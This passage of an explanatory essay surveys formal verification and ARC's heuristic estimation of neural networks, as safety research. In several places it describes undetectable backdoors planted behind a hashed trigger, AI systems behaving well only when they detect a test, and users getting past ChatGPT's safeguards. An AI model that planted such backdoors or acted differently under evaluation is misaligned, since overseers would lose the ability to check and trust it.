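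Suppose a network controls the drain of a water tank. The world model might be that water flows in at no more than 3 liters per second, and the specification might be that the tank never overflows. The verifier would have to prove that the network always opens the drain early enough. If a burst pipe delivers 5 liters per second, the tank may overflow even though the proof is correct.

The main argument for this approach is that testing cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that conditions in use will resemble those in the test, and a system that can recognize a test may behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers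 later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade once they had better theory. The comparison supports using theory, but engineers also test materials and add safety margins, and they usually have no proof about everything that might happen to a bridge.

One objection is that nobody can write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalize in general, but they point to existing theoretical proposals and note that people can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. Both approaches help when people can define the harm but disagree about details, though they still miss any kind of harm that every specification omits.

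The world model is an even larger obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect that matters for the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research direction but describes them as still hard to build. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend erring on the side of caution where the facts are uncertain, for example by allowing for an inflow of 10 liters per second. This is sensible for a tank, but for a language model that talks to millions of people, a cautious world model would have to allow for almost any human reaction to a sentence, including a harmful one, so the verifier could prove very little.

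Another reply is that AI systems could learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a simplified, checkable model of their environment as they act in it, and cites work in which researchers could measure the error of such simplifications. But if the measurements come from experience, they will be least informative about situations the agent has rarely or never met, which are the situations people wanted a proof for.

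Interpretability could supply some of the missing knowledge, but it is not yet reliable enough to support a guarantee. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly. The results for replacement networks are an example, since an auditor could have a valid proof about a feature that has the wrong label.

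### What its proponents did next

Dalrymple went on to run Safeguarded AI, a research program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings, to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the program had canceled its plan to develop specialized AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. The program would focus on verification tools, and a formally verified firewall was the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

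Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, now directs the program. In May 2026, she wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the program would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The program had moved £18 million from the canceled work to the tools.

These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, and are not an admission that the critics were right about world models. Still, the program has moved toward software, where specifications are easier to write and the world model can be a description of a processor. Ammann also acknowledges that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, and people will need better tools to examine them. One proposed safeguard is a monitor that checks, while the system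 is running, whether observations still fit the world model. In the tank example, it could sound an alarm when the inflow exceeds 3 liters per second, which would help if there were still time to respond.

Proofs about neural networks are still part of the program, and Ammann is interested in certificates that are themselves networks. Suppose a controller halves a machine's error x at every step. The two-ReLU network that computes |x| can serve as a certificate that the error shrinks toward zero, because its output also halves at every step. A checker only has to confirm what happens in one step, however long the machine runs. For systems too complicated for anyone to write such a network by hand, AI could train one.

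Gross similarly told Filan that it makes much more sense to prove things about what an AI system produces, such as code, than about the system itself. He thought a critical system probably should not contain a general language model if a smaller program could do the job. Filan objected that airlines still employ pilots and airports still employ controllers, presumably because nobody can write a program that does those jobs as well. Gross allowed that some important tasks may need a system too messy to prove things about directly. In that case, he would simplify the system, work out the principles behind it, and have an AI write a new version that follows them and is easier to verify.

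## Explanations that are not proofs: the Alignment Research Center's alternative

When a network is too messy for proofs, Gross proposes changing the network, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would rather use a different kind of argument. Its researchers still want to work out a network's behavior from its weights, but they do not expect to prove the results for large networks. They look for reasoned estimates instead, and accept that later discoveries can overturn them.

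### Why proof may be too strict

In the largest-of-four networks, the shorter proofs gave looser bounds. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to parts of a network interacting in ways unrelated to why it works. A proof must allow for the worst possible effect of each of these interactions, so structureless noise made the shortest proofs' bounds too loose to be useful.

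In one of ARC's examples, a neuron that detects curves in an image network feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. The weights between the two make it fairly clear why the later neuron responds to curves. But a proof would also have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. Researchers who study such circuits normally assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

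Proving that something lacks structure is hard in mathematics too. The decimal digits of π look random, so a tenth of them should be zeros. Hardly anyone doubts this, but ARC lists it among the statements whose proofs people consider out of reach. A proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern that could make zeros even slightly more or less common.

### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

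ARC calls its alternative a heuristic explanation: an argument that assumes parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the main rule. If we can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we should guess that

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and revise the guess if we later find a connection.

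They illustrate the rule with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold for about one x in 85, so there should be about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. This error is unsurprising because small counts vary a lot by chance.

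Asking about x and x + 1 instead produces a more serious kind of error. The same reasoning still predicts about 1.2 pairs, but there are none, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for chance, not for how likely someone is to notice a connection like this one.

Accounting for a real connection can make an estimate worse. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a typical number. This doubles the estimate for twin primes. But other corrections lower it, and all the known corrections together leave it only about 30% above the original. Making only the first correction therefore gives a result further from the best estimate than making none.

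Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that does this kind of reasoning. It would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and return a best guess of the quantity's value. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, the estimator would always give an answer. The NP and coNP limit on short certificates would not apply to it, because it does not have to rule out every counterexample.

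Estimating a quantity by taking the midpoint of its provable range would not work. Suppose A and B are each true or false, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The provable range for the probability of each of the four combinations is then 0 to 1, so the midpoint rule gives each a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as giving the same answer when someone repeats an argument, and knew of no estimator that had them all.

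### Surprise accounting

People can compare proofs by their length and the tightness of their bounds. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures two things in the same unit:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The surprise of the explanation comes from the facts in it that happened to work out for no stated reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior still seems to someone who accepts the explanation.

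ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each receive all eight inputs and combine them using seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some wires. A final OR gate joins the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, and the task is to explain why.

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.

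The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. It costs 1 bit to note that this gate is an OR and not an AND. The remaining surprise is

256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits

for a total of about 107.25.

The next explanation adds a pattern in the NOT gates. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. At the seven later places, either both wires have one or neither does. These 15 facts take 15 bits to state and imply that the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between matching wires is −1 at the inputs and halves with each layer of gates, so it is −0.125 at the final OR. That gate outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE, which now has a probability of 0.21875 instead of 0.25. This lowers the remaining surprise to 91.17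 bits, but the explanation is now 16 bits long, so the total barely changes.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven facts take 7 bits. Together with the NOT pattern, they mean that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, just as "not a or not b" is the opposite of "a and b". One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output.

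| What the explanation uses | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The final OR and the NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last explanation is also a proof, but the two before it only make the result less surprising. In other cases, the best explanation may never become a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

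The NOT pattern by itself saves less than a tenth of a bit, but the full explanation depends on it. A search that kept only patterns with an obvious immediate benefit might discard it. This could be a problem for ARC, which hopes to find explanations of neural networks by gradually adjusting them to reduce the total surprise.

ARC has also tried a heuristic explanation on the largest-of-four network. Gabriel Wu, who was visiting ARC, roughly followed the reasoning of the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that his estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. But unlike a valid lower bound, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy. Estimates of noise carry a similar risk. When Gross and colleagues estimated the noise by treating it as random, their figure was below the true value.

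### Estimating without sampling

In November 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that an estimator can always do this if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) admits that ARC has no clear definition of this word, but the usual idea is that one should never assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a circuit's average output is 0, but the circuit outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 and keep assuming an average of 0 for the rest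 until it was given a structural reason to change that estimate. This seems perverse for an ordinary circuit, but it makes more sense for an AI system that might behave well whenever it detects a test.

The hoped-for benefit is greatest for rare events. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

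10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But the combined estimate is only valid if the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC began with networks whose weights are random, where assuming independence is safest because training hasn't arranged the weights. The two-ReLU network that computes |x| shows how to find an average without sampling. If x follows a standard bell curve, the average output is √(2/π), or about 0.798. An estimate from running the network on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

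Deeper networks have no such simple formula. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that carries an approximate description of the activations from one layer to the next. A basic version tracks the average of each neuron and how much pairs of neurons vary together. More detailed versions add relationships among three or four neurons, but every version ignores the rest.

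Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using the average over 17 billion random inputs as the true answer. With two hidden layers, their best versions were about as accurate as sampling with 1,000 times as much computation. With four hidden layers, sampling needed between 10 and 100 times as much computation to match them. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. They also proved, for a class of nonlinear functions that does not include ReLU, that the method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough and the required error is small enough.

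These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, their typical error was below 30% of the true value. That many samples would have missed such an event 99 times out of 100. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

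In 2026, ARC announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates. The opening round uses networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, a depth at which ARC's own method struggles. The rules in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allow any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid sampling.

### Trained networks are much harder

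Training arranges the weights, so interactions that are negligible in a random network can become important. ARC compares explaining a trained network to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step, which ARC does not have yet, would update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

It has, however, tried to explain some finished networks by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes very small networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest:

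| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Nearly exact estimate of the error rate |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Estimate about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Rough account of 5 of the 16 neurons, no adequate estimate |

The smallest network makes a mistake on about one input in 13,000. To explain why it makes so few, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions in which the network is linear. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions, and 22 for two coefficients being nearly equal in each of two other regions.

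This method does not work for the largest network, which has too many regions. ARC could describe some of its neurons, including one that roughly stores the largest number seen before the latest one. But most of the other neurons have many more connections, and the errors in these approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC says an estimate that matched sampling for this network would be a major research breakthrough.

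Both proofs and estimates have worked on the largest-of-four networks, which have about 19 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network, so size alone does not determine the difficulty. Still, if a network with 432 parameters is too hard, estimates for language models are a long way off.

ARC's approach depends on two bets: that every behavior of a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director considers the first very likely and gives the second less than even odds. The director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

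Others doubt particular steps. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, one participant argued that explaining anything interesting requires solving "capacity allocation", roughly the problem of deciding what an explanation of limited size should cover, and that this seems extremely hard. A later reply said that ARC's newer plan doesn't require solving this problem, because an estimator can start with no explanation for a random network and receive one only for structure that is not random. This may remove one obstacle, but someone still has to find the structure, which was hard even for the 432-parameter network. A reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* recommended the more modest project of testing which assumptions hold when people analyze real models. That seems a sensible way to learn how often independence fails.

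### What would make an estimate safe to rely on?

The mistake about consecutive primes is easy to find because everyone knows about even numbers. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which connections matter. ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, so it needs a way to tell when it has searched enough.

Surprise accounting offers a standard for when an explanation is good enough. Training selects a network from a huge number of possibilities, and one can measure the strength of that selection in bits. If an explanation's total surprise is no greater than that number of bits, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC thinks the explanation of its smallest network, with a total surprise of 40 bits, plausibly meets this standard. The standard is much harder to apply to a large model, because the size of the weights gives only an upper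 limit on the amount of selection.

Consistency is another possible requirement. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argue that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is its estimate of a quantity Y given an argument π, then

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

An estimator whose arguments imply that its answer is 0.1 too low should have given a higher answer. This requirement is reasonable, but it covers only errors that the available arguments reveal. An estimator given no argument about even numbers could meet it and still predict 1.2 pairs of consecutive primes.

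ARC's plan for using the estimates makes errors more dangerous. As Winer describes it, developers would estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. Training could lower the estimate by making the model safer, or by pushing the model toward dangerous structure that the estimator misses. A sound proof avoids this weakness because a proved upper limit on the probability holds even if the model was trained to lower that limit. Winer says the estimator would have to stay accurate under this kind of training, which is a much stronger requirement than being accurate for typical networks.

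People also could not judge the explanation by reading it, because ARC expects that it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Only the estimating algorithm has to be able to use it. An engineer would learn as little from reading it as from reading one of Marabou's certificates, but the certificate would assure them that no exception exists.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

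Structure is even harder to find when someone has hidden it. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier of some kinds of networks can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect. For certain networks, this holds even if the buyer can examine all the weights.

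A simplified example shows why an estimate may not help. Suppose a network misbehaves only if a hash of its input equals a particular 256-bit number. Under the presumption of independence, each bit of the hash is treated as a coin toss, so the estimated probability of misbehavior is 2⁻²⁵⁶. This estimate is excellent for random inputs, but the supplier chose the number by hashing a known trigger and can use that trigger at any time. The buyer has no practical way to work out the trigger from the number.

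The cryptographic result also limits proofs. If an efficient method could prove that clean networks of this kind have no backdoor, anyone could detect the backdoored ones because the method would fail on them. So no efficient method can prove this for most of the clean networks.

ARC proposes building the explanation while the model trains, an approach it calls "train and explain". One algorithm trains the network, and a second follows every step and records the structure as it appears, using about as much computation as the training. In the hash example, the second algorithm would record the supplier choosing the trigger and computing its hash. Whoever creates a backdoor has to use the secret at some point, so a complete record of the process should contain it. ARC has also studied a formal version of the problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

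This could help a developer who worries about what training has put into its own model. It would help the buyer of a finished network much less, because the supplier can withhold or forge the training record. ARC also does not require the estimator to check the explanation. If training tried many random networks and kept an unusually bad one, the observing algorithm could report this but might have no short way to demonstrate it, so the estimator would have to accept the report without checking it. The trusted base would then include the observing algorithm and the training record, whereas Marabou's certificates avoid this kind of trust.

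### Changing the network so that proofs work

Gross recognizes the same difficulties but sees no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. He would retrain networks to remove noise or to put systematic arrangements in place of those that work only on average.

His example was a network that relies on many random directions being nearly perpendicular. With 1,000 directions, a proof must check 499,500 pairs, and Gross told Filan that a substantially faster method would require solving open problems in computer science. Directions that follow a rule can be much easier to handle. For example, start with (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Write each one twice in a row, first unchanged and then with the second copy's signs reversed:

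(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

All four directions are perpendicular to one another, and repeating the step gives eight, then sixteen, and so on. One short argument proves that every pair is perpendicular at every size. However, this rule never gives more directions than there are dimensions, and the largest-of-four networks copy 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions. A practical replacement would need a rule that gives more directions than dimensions and still has a short proof.

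The evidence on retraining is mixed. Retraining greatly tightened Ladner and Althoff's bound for a replacement network, but the bound was still weak. Many correct labels still could not be proved robust for the hardest of the networks that Kaulen trained to be provably robust.

Much therefore depends on how far a large model's abilities rely on arrangements that work only on average. If developers can remove those arrangements without losing much performance, Gross's approach is better, because it ends in a proof and does not require trusting anyone's training record. Once a buyer had retrained a hostile supplier's network into a form that can be proved safe, a proof covering every allowed input would rule out a backdoor. If removing the arrangements greatly reduces performance, developers will be reluctant to do it, and an estimate may be the best anyone can get for the models people use.
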